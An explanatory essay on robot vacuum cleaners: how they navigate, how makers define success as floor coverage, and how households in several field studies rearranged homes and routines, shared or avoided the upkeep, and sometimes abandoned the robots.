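# Who adapts to whom when robots clean the home

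## What is a cleaning robot told to do, and what does its owner want?

A robot vacuum cleaner is a low, usually round machine that drives itself across a floor, sweeping and sucking up dirt. The Swedish company Electrolux put the first one on general sale in 2001, at around $1,500. The American company iRobot followed in September 2002 with the Roomba, which became the best known. By 2010 iRobot claimed six million sales, a figure that Vaussard, Fink and colleagues (2014) quote in *Lessons learned from robotic vacuum cleaners entering the home ecosystem*.

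People who buy a cleaning robot often find that they have to change their home a little. Several research teams have recorded owners picking up socks, tying back cables and moving chairs. Households therefore share the work of adapting with the engineers who design the robot to suit homes. How much each side has to adapt depends on what the robot can do and, separately, on what its makers set it to do, which is easier to overlook.

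### How the robot finds its way

Early models worked without a map. The iRobot patent *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* gives a good account of how. A patent comes close to a written statement of what such a machine is for, though it is not the program of any particular robot on sale.

The robot in the patent has two driven wheels, a brush, and a bumper with a sensor near each end. When it hits a chair leg, one sensor usually fires before the other, and the controller estimates the angle of contact from the delay. Infrared sensors pointing at the floor detect drops such as stairs, and turning away from a drop takes priority over everything else. Another sensor detects when a wheel hangs free, which happens at the edge of a stair but also when the robot has climbed onto a lamp base or a pile of cords.

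The robot follows a few movement rules. It spirals outwards from its starting point until it bumps into something, follows the edge for a while, then sets off in a straight line. At the next bump, it turns in a random direction away from the obstacle and drives on. After a number of bounces, usually 6 to 13, it can go back to following an edge. The program fits into 16 kilobytes of memory.

The inventors compare random bouncing to gas released in one chamber of a divided box. The gas eventually spreads evenly, but most of it stays near where it started for a long time. Two rooms joined by a narrow passage are hard to cover, because the robot may use up its running time before it finds the passage. Following edges helps it get through.

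Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, replaced counting wheel turns as the way to work out a robot's position. Wheels slip, and the errors add up until the calculated position has little to do with where the robot is. With SLAM, the robot measures its surroundings with a laser or a camera, compares the result with the map it has built so far to work out where it is, and adds anything new to the map. It repeats this as it moves, so it can clean in orderly rows and return to its dock when there is no floor left to clean.

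Vaussard and colleagues timed seven robots in a mock two-room flat of 15.5 square metres. Three moved at random, and four mapped the flat, three with a camera pointed at the ceiling and one with a laser. Even the slowest mapping robot finished three times faster, on average, than the random ones. This is partly because a robot without a map can't reliably estimate how much floor it has covered, so it keeps going long after it has stopped reaching new areas.

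A map of walls and furniture doesn't show small objects left on the floor, so makers added cameras that recognise them. According to *Robotic vacuum cleaners*, a 2022 explainer in the engineering magazine Ingenia, Samsung and iRobot trained their software on thousands of pictures of common household obstacles, including socks and electrical cables. Owners can also mark areas on the map where the robot must not go. *Advancing Household Robotics* (2024) assigns the years 2000 to 2018 to gyroscopes and collision-based maps, and places laser and camera mapping after that. In practice these stages overlapped, since the laser robot in the mock flat was on sale years before 2018.

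### What makes a good run

iRobot's engineers, in the patent, judge a cleaning robot mainly by coverage, the share of the available floor that it visits in a fixed time. They also look at the cleaning rate, the area of newly cleaned floor per unit of time. A robot with a cleaning head of width *w* and a speed *v* passes over floor at a rate of *w* × *v*. The patent gives a width of 15 to 25 centimetres and a speed of about 0.3 metres a second. Taking the middle width, that comes to some 3.7 square metres a minute, enough to finish a 21-square-metre room in under six minutes if the robot never crossed its own path. A randomly moving robot crosses its own path more and more as the run goes on, so its cleaning rate drops well below *w* × *v*.

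The engineers also consider "perceived effectiveness". They favour movements that look deliberate because users think a robot that moves this way works better. They mention ease of use, cost and collisions as well.

Coverage calculations treat a patch of floor as clean once the robot has passed over it. *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba* (Chuchro, 2022) formally defines the task as visiting every unoccupied place in a space that contains obstacles and is unknown at the start. This definition includes neither dirt nor the people in the house, but it is a sensible way to give a cheap machine a task it can make progress on. The makers' definition of the job adds only rules for avoiding drops, getting free when stuck, and returning to the dock.

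Vaussard and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, for six months in 2011. The households wanted the whole floor cleaned, and missed spots in the middle of a room annoyed them, so the maker and the owner agree on coverage. But they also worried about fragile things on the floor and wanted the robot to follow a path they could understand. Eight of the nine called its movements stupid or impossible to understand. Six did not want to rely on it while they were out, which removes much of the benefit of a machine that works by itself. The households also cared about noise. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019), a review of a competition for household robots, likewise reports that people prefer robots that move silently and do not damage the floor, especially if the robots are to clean at night.

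The owner wants a clean home with nothing broken, little noise, and few demands on anyone's attention. That comes from only nine households, however, and even they wanted different things. The researchers sorted them into types, from "spartan" cleaners who barely notice dirt to "manic" ones who notice every crumb. One factory setting is unlikely to suit both. A spartan cleaner might be happy with a robot that starts itself from time to time, while a manic one would want to schedule it by room and hour, and would probably watch it work.

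### Two kinds of failure

AI safety researchers have terms for the difference between what a robot is told to do and what people want from it. A robot's *specification* is what its makers built it to achieve, as written in its goals, rules and measures of success. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish between what a designer would ideally want, the stand-in the designer writes down, and what the system does. In their example, the designer of a mug-carrying robot wants the mug moved promptly and nothing broken, and might write down a penalty for slowness and some encouragement to keep a distance from other objects. The designer of a robot vacuum wants a clean home and uses how much of the floor the robot covers as the stand-in.

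*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. A household appliance needs a slightly different definition, because the designer and the user don't know each other. iRobot could implement exactly what it intended and still disappoint a family in Lausanne. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) makes the same point about AI products in general, that the specifications a vendor chooses may not be enough to solve the problem.

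A home robot has a *specification failure* when it does what its makers built it to do but not what its owner wanted. It has a *capability failure* when it pursues the right goal but cannot reach it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar distinction between an agent trying to do what a person wants and being competent to do it.

One way to tell a capability failure from a specification failure is to imagine the robot with perfect senses and a perfect body but the same goals. The failure was one of capability if the problem goes away, and one of specification if the robot does the same unwelcome thing more skillfully.

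Take a robot stuck on a cable. The cable jams the brush and the motor stalls. In the iRobot patent the controller can then cut the brush motor, try escape movements after one, four and seven seconds, and restart the brush at thirteen. If the stalls keep adding up, it shuts the robot down. The makers wanted the robot to get free and so did the owner, but the robot couldn't manage it. That is a capability failure. (Damage to the cable is another matter, since nothing in a coverage goal puts a price on cables.)

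In 2016, Ingenia recounts, robot vacuums went viral for failing to avoid pet mess, even though they could map their surroundings. This was a specification failure, because a robot that spreads mess through a house is still covering the floor as designed. Better sensors alone would not have prevented it, since the robot's goal still counted the soiled patch as floor to visit.

One family in the Lausanne study ran its Roomba in the kitchen overnight, and the noise woke them in their bedrooms upstairs. The robot was doing its job, which was to cover the floor whether or not anyone was asleep. A maker could fairly reply that it designed the machine to run while nobody is home, but that still means the maker and the family had different jobs in mind.

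Other incidents are harder to classify. The Lausanne households noticed that the robot lost dirt it had already collected when it moved from one kind of floor to another, for instance onto a carpet. This is a capability failure, since a better brush or dustbin might fix it. But dropping dirt doesn't lower a robot's coverage score, so the makers couldn't detect the problem from their main measure.

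In the mock flat, two of the camera-guided robots failed in half their runs to reach a spot between the sofa, a wall and a bin. Another camera-guided robot reached it in all eleven of its runs because it was programmed to clean in narrower rows, which took longer. The two quicker robots couldn't reach the spot reliably, partly because their makers had in effect given up some corners for speed, perhaps without knowing it.

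Another reason a case can be both a specification failure and a capability failure is that the diagnosis changes with the hardware. If iRobot had added a rule against driving through pet mess to a robot that has only a bumper, the robot would still have driven through it, because a bumper does not register something soft and flat. Correcting the specification would have uncovered a capability failure. If a robot with that rule also had a camera and software trained to recognise mess, and still left the carpet looking as it did in 2016, it would have the right goal but have failed to reach it.

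### Someone has to supply the conditions

Machines work only under certain conditions. A train needs rails, and a dishwasher needs someone to scrape the plates. The older floor robots reviewed in the iRobot patent had such requirements too. RoboKent could clean only simple rectangular areas, such as long hallways. Cye had to start at a registration spot that the user had installed, and it could get lost if someone moved or blocked the spot.

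The patent's own robot dropped both of those demands but kept others. In its preferred version, the user presses buttons to enter the approximate size of the room. None of the seven robots that Vaussard and colleagues tested could clean a long-pile carpet, because their bodies sat too close to the ground. Hartwell (2022), in *Sensor breakdown*, remembers early models getting stuck on thick rugs. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* judged in 2019 that steps, wet floors, rough carpets and uneven surfaces would still keep robots out of most homes. That is too pessimistic for robot vacuum cleaners, which are less ambitious than the competition's machines and were already in household use by the million, but they face much the same obstacles.

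A robot that cleans on a timer needs a charged battery and a powered dock. Most of the Lausanne households switched the robot off and unplugged the dock between runs to save electricity, so the robot could not start by itself. They had reason to do this, since some of the docks and robots in the laboratory drew several watts while idle.

Either the maker or the household can supply a missing condition. The maker can build a robot that copes with more, while the household can lift the cable, roll up the rug, or put up with a corner that stays dusty. The household's part is called *accommodation*, which means any change a household makes to its home, routines or expectations so that a robot can work. *Alignment burden* is the wider term for the work of bringing a machine's behaviour into line with what people want, whoever does it. An engineer who trains a camera to recognise socks carries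 some of that burden, and so does a parent who picks the socks up.

The closest published term to "alignment burden" is "alignment debt", which comes from research on chatbots and similar systems. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do when a system does not fit their language, their internet connection or what they need to know. Alignment debt covers only the user's work, while alignment burden also includes the maker's and so leaves open how the two divide it.

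*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points to related research on "repair burden distribution", meaning who has to notice and correct a misfit. It also draws on Shen and colleagues' synthesis of more than 400 papers, in which they argue that alignment runs in two directions, with AI adapting to people and people to AI.

People adapt to chatbots largely by rephrasing questions and lowering their hopes, which is hard to see. Adaptation is easier to see with a cleaning robot. When a cable lies in its path, either the maker has built the robot to handle cables or someone in the house has to move the cable.

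## What do households change when a cleaning robot moves in?

In many of the homes that researchers have visited, people moved cables so that a robot could clean. Five field studies published between 2006 and 2021 record what else they lifted, cut, covered or removed. The studies are small, and four of the five concern Roombas that are now more than a decade old, but together they follow households from the week before the robot arrived to a year or more afterwards.

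### The five studies

Jodi Forlizzi, a design researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Carl DiSalvo published *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* in 2006. It was a four-month ethnographic study of people using the Roomba at home as they went about their ordinary lives. According to *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021), the study showed that users had to adapt the home before the robot could do its job well, and that the way a robot first came into a household affected who felt responsible for it.

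Any new vacuum cleaner may change how a family cleans for a while, so Forlizzi (2007), in *How robotic products become social products*, gave six families in Pittsburgh and Harrisburg either a Roomba or a Hoover Flair, a light upright vacuum that does much the same job but needs someone to push it. Forlizzi (2008), in *The Product Ecology*, lists follow-ups after one, three, six and twelve months. The Flair changed nobody's routine. Among the families with a Roomba, two gave up the vacuum cleaner they already had, and one altered the home to suit the robot. Both machines cleaned about equally well, so the difference probably came from the Roomba's ability to move by itself. But only three of the families had a Roomba, and even six are too few to generalise from, as *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, which sponsored the study, acknowledges.

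The largest study of people new to robots took place around Atlanta between June 2007 and August 2008. In *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave Roombas to 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance. They visited each household a week before the robot came, when people unpacked it, and two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out after the fourth visit, so there were 149 visits in all. At the first visit, people drew a plan of their home and coloured the areas where they meant to run the robot, and later they coloured the areas where they had run it.

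Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) report in *Robots in the Wild* that after two months people found it hard to say what they did with the robot. The researchers had not fully expected this problem, and the plans helped with it. One woman said she no longer kept track of the robot, any more than she did of her refrigerator. People therefore probably under-reported what they did by habit, including any tidying up for the robot. The sample was also unusual, since 46 of the 48 adults had a degree. iRobot donated the machines, and the households kept them afterwards.

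Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) used a similar design in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, which followed nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, between March and October 2011. Vaussard and colleagues reported the same households' complaints about noise and baffling movements. Households with pets received a Roomba 563 PET and the others a Roomba 520. The researchers held 44 interviews and asked people to keep cleaning diaries. They recruited only households interested in trying a robot, and they warn against generalising from so few households.

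Schneiders and colleagues, at Aalborg University in Denmark, studied newer machines, and most of their participants had bought their own. Each of the 24 households had at least one robot from 2017 or later, and 21 already owned a robot when the study began. The researchers interviewed 12 of these 21 remotely, partly because of the Covid-19 lockdown, and toured the homes of the other nine. The three households without a robot used a Roborock S6 MaxV for ten days. This model vacuums and mops, has a camera, and lets the owner mark no-go areas in an app.

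Some of the Danish participants came from Facebook groups for robot owners, and 22 of the 27 people interviewed were men. More than half of the households had a robot lawnmower, and one of these had no other robot. The researchers often discuss lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners together, so it is difficult to tell how many households did a particular thing indoors. All the samples lean towards people who liked the idea of a robot, so they probably understate how many households would refuse to change anything for one.

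### From folded rugs to a new flat

The changes differ most in how long they last. *Preparation* means changes that people repeat before each run. People in Atlanta folded up rugs, put away wires, picked up clutter and blocked the robot's way with whatever was at hand, such as toy cars. A man in Lausanne who lived alone put his coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs out of the way, and he was still doing so after six months. One Danish household began each morning by going round the house to clear the floor.

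Some Danish households went further and stopped leaving things on the floor at all. It is hard to say whether this still counts as preparation, because people tidy throughout the day instead of just before the robot starts.

People have to prepare the home before every run, and they sometimes forget. One Danish owner started the robot remotely without having moved the cables and a bag under a desk. The robot sent an error message and the floor stayed dirty. When a robot stops during a run, someone has to *rescue* it by freeing, moving or restarting it. A parent of three in the same study ran the robot only when somebody was at home, for fear of having left something on the floor. If the robot sucked up an object in a child's room, it would stop and "the cleaning trip is wasted".

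Households need to make other changes only once. An Atlanta household put a book under a lamp that the Roomba kept trying to climb. Another cut the tassels off a rug because the robot got stuck on them. In Lausanne, a family of six bought covers for the cables of its television and games console and spent quite some time fitting them. Other households moved furniture, for example to let the robot pass between two shelves.

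The Danish households made the biggest changes to their homes. One bought new legs to raise a couch above the ten centimetres its robot needed. Owners clipped cables off the floor and mounted furniture on the walls, and one designed feet for a pair of speakers so that the robot would not scratch them. At least five households took out door thresholds. In one, the robot had been getting stuck entering or leaving several rooms. Once the thresholds were gone, it could reach every room without anyone carrying it, and the owners stopped vacuuming by hand.

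The Danish households did much more carpentry, probably because a fixed change takes effort once and then helps on every run, which suits people who run the robot often and expect to keep it. One owner said, "The better it can do its job, the less we have to do." Most of the Danish participants had chosen their robots, some had owned one for several years, and a few ran theirs every day. The Atlanta and Lausanne households were trying out a free robot for six months. Seventeen of the 24 Danish households also lived in houses, where people may have more freedom to remove a threshold than in a rented flat.

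A few people took the robot into account when choosing a home or furniture. One Danish owner had planned a new house around having a robot. Another had not replaced any furniture yet but intended to check that new pieces would work with the vacuum. One couple who already wanted to move had one of the Roborocks for ten days. After trying it, they began to look for door thresholds and small corners when they viewed flats. They decided to buy their own robot and signed a lease on a flat they described as "robot friendly".

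The couple took only ten days to acquire a new requirement for a home, though they were going to move anyway and the robot must have been one of many considerations. The Atlanta researchers could not have seen anything similar, because they accepted only households with no plans to move. The rule was sensible, since the layout of a home affects how people use the robot.

Households also accommodate the robot by changing their routines, which leaves the home looking much as it did. The Lausanne family whose Roomba woke them at night started running it before they went out for a walk or into the garden. In Atlanta, people had trouble finding a place for the dock. It had to be near a socket, but they didn't like seeing a vacuum cleaner in the open. When they hid it behind a couch or in an unused room, they forgot they had a robot. One family settled on a spot under a table by the front door,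 where guests would hardly notice the robot and the family would see it on the way out and remember to switch it on.

Several homes lacked a suitable socket for the dock. Three of the nine Lausanne households had too few sockets in the living room, and in two of those the sockets were too high on the wall for the dock's cable to reach from the floor. Forlizzi's families in Pennsylvania wanted a closet with an electrical outlet, according to NSF. Ordinary vacuum cleaners are kept in closets but need electricity only while someone is using them, so few builders have had a reason to put outlets there.

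### Accidents, then fixes, then habit

Sung and colleagues call their account of how a robot settles into a home *Domestic Robot Ecology*. It has four stages:

1. *Pre-adoption*: people learn about the robot and form expectations of it.
2. *Adoption*: they use it for the first time and get a first impression.
3. *Adaptation*: they find out what it can and can't do, and change things to suit it.
4. *Use and retention*: they settle into a routine and look after the machine.

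The researchers took these stages from earlier work on how people take up new technology and sorted their Atlanta interviews into them, so the interviews can't show that there are exactly four. They do show what happened and in roughly what order, and the Swiss study supports that order. Fink and colleagues had planned to develop their own model but found that their observations mostly fitted this one.

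People began to accommodate the robot within minutes. In Atlanta, they ran it for up to 15 minutes on the first day and followed it around, picking up wires and removing rugs. They also tested it by sending it towards the stairs and over door thresholds, and parents put their feet in its way to see whether it would hurt a child. One person with chemically treated concrete floors looked for scratches. In Lausanne, some households spent up to 20 minutes clearing cables, papers and chairs before starting the robot, while others cleared nothing. First impressions were good, and the average overall rating in Atlanta rose from 4.6 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

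Over the following weeks, the Roombas in the Atlanta homes broke a full-sized mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. This model could not map a house, but people were fairly forgiving at this stage because they thought it was still learning its way around. As they learned how the robot moved, they rearranged their homes to suit it.

The man with the coffee table did this one problem at a time. In the first days he often came home from work to find the robot stuck, and each time he worked out what had stopped it and fixed it. After a week he considered his flat "Roomba-safe" and was happy to have stopped vacuuming by hand. Most households took longer. Sung and colleagues put the period of active adaptation at about a month, and in their methods paper they say that routines took around two months to settle.

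By the sixth month, the Atlanta households were in the habit of folding the rugs and putting away the wires. They had also learned to look after the robot, since it often failed to run or to find its dock when it was dirty. Some people kept its cleaning brush beside their house keys or a kitchen appliance to remind themselves to use it. Sung and colleagues saw little change in how often people ran the robot between the second month and the sixth, but they heard about more technical faults.

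Fink and colleagues describe the last stage a little differently, writing that their households had stopped making changes because the home already suited the robot. The two accounts agree if Fink and colleagues mean only fixed changes, such as a cable cover on the wall, and not preparation repeated before each run, such as putting the coffee table back on the sofa. That preparation is part of the routine in the last stage and continues for as long as the household uses the robot in the same way.

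Not everyone kept to this timetable. One Atlanta household was still experimenting with the remote control and the timer after two months. Another left its Roomba unused for four months and started running it regularly only after taking it to a holiday cottage.

### What people stopped expecting

Before the robot arrived, all 30 Atlanta households coloured their whole indoor area as space for it to clean. Most had been vacuuming about once a week and planned to vacuum every day with the robot. One family coloured all three floors and left out only the garage, which it didn't consider indoors. Six months later, the same family ran the robot in the busiest parts of the house, such as the living room and kitchen. Another household had expected the Roomba to replace most of its vacuuming but used it to clean particular spots.

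The robot's lack of a map explains much of this. People could not rely on it to navigate a whole house, so they shut it in one room at a time and chose a different room for the next run. Sung and colleagues describe this as a notable strategy, but they do not say how many households used it or how many reduced their plans as much as that family did. The first plans may also have been rather careless, because it is easy to colour in a whole house before seeing the robot work.

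People in Lausanne intended to use the robot everywhere, but according to the diaries, 35 per cent of its runs were in the kitchen, 28 per cent in the living room and only 2 per cent in the bathroom, where people feared that a wet floor would damage it. A third of the runs lasted no more than 15 minutes, since people tended to switch the robot off before it had finished. Many had expected it to pass once over every spot and to clean better than their old vacuum in less time.

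A household that lowers its expectations is accommodating the robot just as much as one that removes a threshold. This may even be the most common form of accommodation, and it is the easiest to overlook because it leaves no visible change in the home. The Atlanta researchers noticed it only because they had asked people to write down their expectations beforehand.

Low initial expectations seem to have helped people accept the robot. In Lausanne, people who later adopted it had rated it 4.5 out of 7 on average before seeing it, while those who later rejected it had rated it 5.7. Only 15 people supplied usable ratings, so the gap could easily be chance, though it makes sense that people who expect less are harder to disappoint. A Danish couple bought their robot hoping it would fit under the couch. It did not, but they were pleased with it anyway because it ran so often that there was less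 dust and dog hair throughout the house.

### Households that would rather not

*Abandonment* is a household's decision to stop using the robot. One man in Atlanta said before the robot came that he would rather not use it if he had to clear wires off the floor for it. He ran it a few times, had to pick things up before each run, and stopped. A second household was happy with the cleaning but stopped using the robot after five months because it kept breaking down. A third household ticked ten of the eleven activities on the researchers' checklist after two weeks, but at the final visit it ticked none, not even cleaning.

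Sung and colleagues don't report how many households in the Atlanta study stopped using the robot. Participants may also have found it awkward to admit they had stopped. Nobody reported feeling pressure to use the robot, but one household that had run it only a couple of times in two months apologised and said they should have used it more.

After six months in the Swiss study, three of the nine households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally, and two had stopped using it. None of the four occasional users would have bought one, but all of them wanted to keep the one they had. The study classes a 71-year-old woman as an occasional user but also reports that she stopped using the robot completely after about three months. If she is counted among those who stopped, a third of the households abandoned it.

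Fink and colleagues were surprised that only three participants adopted the robot, since all had volunteered to try one. They found that households generally disliked adjusting their homes. People who lived alone found this easier, because families first had to agree on what to do about a troublesome carpet. A 71-year-old woman worried that the robot would leave marks on her Persian carpets, so she left them where they were and ran it in the kitchen.

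Households elsewhere were also reluctant to change their homes. One of Forlizzi's families, who lived in an older house with a lot of fringed rugs, concluded that "this robot was not designed for this kind of house". In Denmark, at least four households were unwilling or unable to alter their homes. One had a robot that could get into the bathroom but not out, so its owner closed the door before each run. Others carried the robot from place to place, or let it clean part of the home and vacuumed the rest themselves. These households accommodated the robot through their own work, without altering their homes.

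The Swiss researchers concluded that whether a household keeps a robot depends more on people's beliefs than on the physical environment. Some of their cases support this well. The man with the coffee table had vacuumed about once a month before the study, but he came to run the robot daily and took great trouble to make it work. A family that vacuumed every day tried the robot a few times and then refused to use it. One woman, convinced that nobody could clean as well as she did, accepted no help from her husband, a cleaning service or a robot.

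With only nine households, however, the effect of beliefs is hard to separate from the effect of the floors. Two of the homes had door sills that the Roomba could not cross, and neither household became an adopter. One was the family that vacuumed every day, so either its beliefs or its door sill could explain why it rejected the robot. The other household welcomed its sill because it kept the robot in the kitchen. This difference in how the two households saw the same obstacle supports the researchers' view that beliefs matter. The safest conclusion is probably that people's willingness to accommodate a robot depends on their beliefs, while the home determines how much they have to do.

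Affection for the machine may also have played a part. Sung, Guo, Grinter and Christensen (2007) had already found that owners who grew close to their Roomba put effort into fitting it into their homes. In Atlanta, 13 of the 30 households named their robot within two weeks, and those who kept treating it as a social being tended to take better care of it. In Lausanne, only one woman named hers (Elvis), and the researchers thought earlier work had exaggerated the social side. The Swiss households may have been less willing to rearrange the furniture for something they regarded as an appliance, but this is a guess, because nobody has compared the two groups directly.

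Some people were glad of the push to tidy. Some of Forlizzi's families decided that a machine that could clean under the furniture was worth the effort of keeping the floor clear. An Atlanta mother said the clean floor had prompted her to do a major clean of the rest of the house, to bring it up to the same standard. Most of the Lausanne participants said the robot made them more aware of their clutter. The 71-year-old had kept stacks of magazines and newspapers in her living room for more than two years. She felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them, so she cleared them away and was happy to have the space.

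The woman with the magazines had been thinking of clearing them for some time. The mother who bought the cable covers had found the cables annoying for years, especially when she vacuumed, and the robot gave her a reason to deal with them. A simple count of changes would treat clearing the magazines the same as cutting off the rug tassels, as something people did for the robot.

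## Who does the extra work, and does the robot still save time?

Before the robot runs, someone has to fold the rug, which takes a few seconds, and clear the toys off the living-room floor, which takes a few minutes. Someone also has to empty the dustbin, clean the brush and fetch the robot from under the sofa. Researchers have described these jobs in detail but rarely timed them. They have paid more attention to who does them, and their findings conflict.

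### Before, during and after

Soma, Søyseth and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitating Robots at Home*, sort the work that people do for a robot by when they do it. The researchers, at the University of Oslo, call this work facilitation and their scheme the Robot Facilitation Framework. It has three parts:

- *Pre-facilitation* comes before the robot first runs. People have to do some of it, such as placing the dock. The rest is their guess at what will help, such as moving power cords.
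- *Peri-facilitation* continues for as long as the robot is in use. It includes tidying the floor, freeing the robot when it gets stuck, and changing its brushes or blades.
- *Post-facilitation* means larger changes that people make once they know what keeps going wrong, so that they have less to do each day.

The framework is most useful for how it connects daily work with lasting changes. An owner who frees the robot from the same spot every morning learns where the trouble is and can then decide whether to fix it. This is hard to do on the first day, because the owner doesn't yet know how the robot behaves in that home.

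Soma and colleagues admit that the boundaries are unclear. For example, they aren't sure how to classify the book that an Atlanta household slid under a lamp. It was a single change that prevented a recurring problem, but anyone could undo it in a second. They are also unsure about tidying before a run, which happens after the robot has arrived but while it is switched off. For counting work, how often someone has to repeat a change probably matters more than whether it is reversible.

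The framework is based on interviews with just one hospital manager and two owners of robot lawnmowers, and on observations of five older people who borrowed a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Three people for 22 robots

The clearest success is a large Norwegian hospital, which had been using 22 transport robots for nearly ten years. Its planners had designed the building with the robots in mind. The robots follow magnetic markers in the floor and deliver goods to a nook a few metres inside each department.

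The administrators expected the robots to need only an occasional check, but the manager told the researchers that if nobody watches the screen for 10 to 20 minutes, "there is a standstill somewhere". The robots cannot drive around an obstacle or pass one another, so one object left in the way can eventually stop them all. The hospital put up signs, some of them homemade, asking people to keep the route clear.

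Three full-time employees now work in shifts to keep the robots moving. The robots make 400 to 500 deliveries a day, which would otherwise take 15 to 25 full-time staff, so they save the hospital the work of 12 to 22 people after subtracting the three attendants. Three technicians from the manufacturer also worked there full time for the first two or three years. Their work adds up to six to nine years for one person, which is less than the robots save in a single year.

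These figures come from one manager and leave out the time nurses spend keeping the route clear, but the saving is too large for small corrections to matter much. A household has less time to save. Each hospital attendant looks after about seven robots that work all day, whereas a household looks after one robot that replaces perhaps an hour of vacuuming a week. A few minutes of daily tidying can use up most of that hour.

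### Working for Roberto

Guri Verne, a researcher in the same department at Oslo, kept a record of her own garden from 2014 to 2016, after she and her husband bought a robot lawnmower they called Roberto. Her 2017 working paper, *Investigating inseparability, agency and becoming*, describes how they gradually changed the garden to suit the mower. She later published a full study, which *A Framework on Division of Work Tasks between Humans and Robots* (2020) summarises.

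Verne thought about buying a robot mower for several months and visited neighbours to see theirs at work. She knew that parts of her garden were steeper than the manufacturer advised. She and her husband expected to spend some hours laying an electronic fence around the lawn and a guide wire back to the charging station, but they did not expect what came afterwards.

The mower kept stopping on a slope with a tree stump at the top, so the family had the stump ground out. This left a large pile of soil and wood chips, which they cleared with a spade and a wheelbarrow before sowing new grass. Fallen apples jammed the blades, so in late summer Verne looked for apples before work, when she came home and, if she could, before bed. The family stopped watering the lawn in the daytime because the mower could cut the hose, and they switched the mower off while their daughter was trying out tents.

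Whenever the mower stopped with an error, someone had to enter a PIN and restart it. This took Verne about two minutes if she was at home, but the mower stood still for hours if she was at work.

Soma and colleagues tell a very similar story about one of their lawnmower owners, who picked up apples each morning and had a stump removed from the top of a slope. She had found the stump charming and imagined putting flowerpots on it. She later had some regrets, which is partly why she has kept the apple tree, though she has considered removing it. This is probably Verne's garden, so the two accounts should count as one case. The other owner they interviewed also had to check that the mower wasn't stuck and keep the lawn clear of tools and flowerpots.

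Verne sometimes felt that she was working for Roberto, the robot mower, and spending more time on it than on her plants. She began to see a sapling and some old stone steps as obstacles. But she also wondered whether she and her husband were using the robot to make themselves tidy up an unruly garden. If so, some of the work was for their own benefit and can't fairly be blamed on the mower.

According to Schneiders and colleagues, Verne's later study showed less manual gardening and more engineering and electrical work. Someone who likes gardening and dislikes wiring could be worse off after this change, even if it saved time. Gardens have rain, slopes and falling fruit, so Verne's experience is a poor guide to how much work a robot needs indoors. Still, a daily nuisance was followed by a lasting change, much as in the Danish homes where people took out door thresholds.

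### Who looks after the robot?

In the Lausanne cleaning diaries, women, including girls and hired cleaners, did 69 per cent of all the cleaning and 75 per cent of the vacuuming. They were also responsible for 67 per cent of the robot's runs. This surprised Fink and colleagues, because an earlier online survey had found that Roomba users were as likely to be men as women. One mother explained that "since my husband never vacuums it's only me using it".

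Men did 14 per cent of the ordinary vacuuming but 23 per cent of the robot runs, and a single man may account for most of the difference. Of the 178 runs in the diaries with a known user, men made about 41. The man with the coffee table, who lived alone, came to run the robot every day. The diaries covered about a month in total, so he could have made some 30 of those 41 runs. This is only a guess from the totals, but if it is right, the robot hardly changed how couples in the study shared the work.

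Children and teenagers did about a fifth of the vacuuming, far more than their share of cleaning in general. Younger children tended to prefer the robot to the ordinary vacuum cleaner, while teenagers lost interest after trying it once. Only about a tenth of cleaning involved several people working together, and the robot made this more common only briefly.

In 17 of the 20 Danish households with more than one member, the same person always looked after the robot, and the others had little to do with it. In two households, a partner who was at home and wanted the floor cleaned would call or text the person in charge, who then started the robot remotely. One of these partners did this even though she had the app on her own phone.

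The person in charge of the robot seems usually to have been a man, since Schneiders and colleagues generally interviewed whoever had the main responsibility for it, and most of the interviewees were men. This is the reverse of what happened in Lausanne, but some of the participants came from Facebook groups that may well consist mostly of men who enjoy gadgets. The person in charge also doesn't necessarily do all the work around the robot. A man might schedule the runs on his phone while his partner picks up the socks every morning, and these figures don't show how often that happens.

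The earlier American studies found that households shared the cleaning more once they had a robot. NSF reports that the Roomba got more men and younger people in the Pennsylvania families to clean, often in pairs. Sung and colleagues report that men and children in Atlanta also took more responsibility for cleaning. In three of their households, children aged 9 to 12 became the main users. They taught themselves to empty the bin and change the filters by reading the manual, and ended up knowing the procedure better than their parents.

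Schneiders and colleagues say their finding contradicts the one from Pennsylvania, but the two may differ less than they seem to. In one of the Pennsylvania families, a 13-year-old girl gradually took over the Roomba and moved it into her bedroom. Her mother was delighted that she cleaned her room every week without being nagged. This brought a new person into the cleaning, but it also left one person in charge of the robot, as in most of the Danish homes.

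The machines had changed too, because anyone in the room could start an early Roomba by pressing a button, whereas the Danish robots came with apps, maps and schedules, which may favour whoever set them up. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Lausanne households also had Roombas with buttons and did not keep sharing the work. Both studies were so small that the results could easily depend on which families took part.

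### People who cannot bend, lift or rebuild

A robot should be especially useful to people who find an ordinary vacuum cleaner too heavy. Two of the Lausanne participants, aged 62 and 71, avoided using theirs for this reason. The older woman kept hers in the basement and had to carry it upstairs. In Atlanta, people with physical disabilities hoped the Roomba would let them rely less on others to clean their floors. In the Pennsylvania study, one couple in their eighties liked their robot enough to buy a second for the upper floor, which presumably also spared them from carrying the first upstairs.

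But getting the floor ready takes much of the same bending and lifting. *A Framework on Division of Work Tasks between Humans and Robots* draws on 13 people in Norway, some of them older and living alone, who had a robot vacuum cleaner for up to about a month. One older participant asked a brother to fix the cables under the bed, explaining that if the robot had got stuck there, "I would not have been able to come down there." Another stacked chairs because they kept stopping the robot. One person took a carpet away after the robot caught on its tassels, and wondered in the diary whether the robot was made for rooms without carpets.

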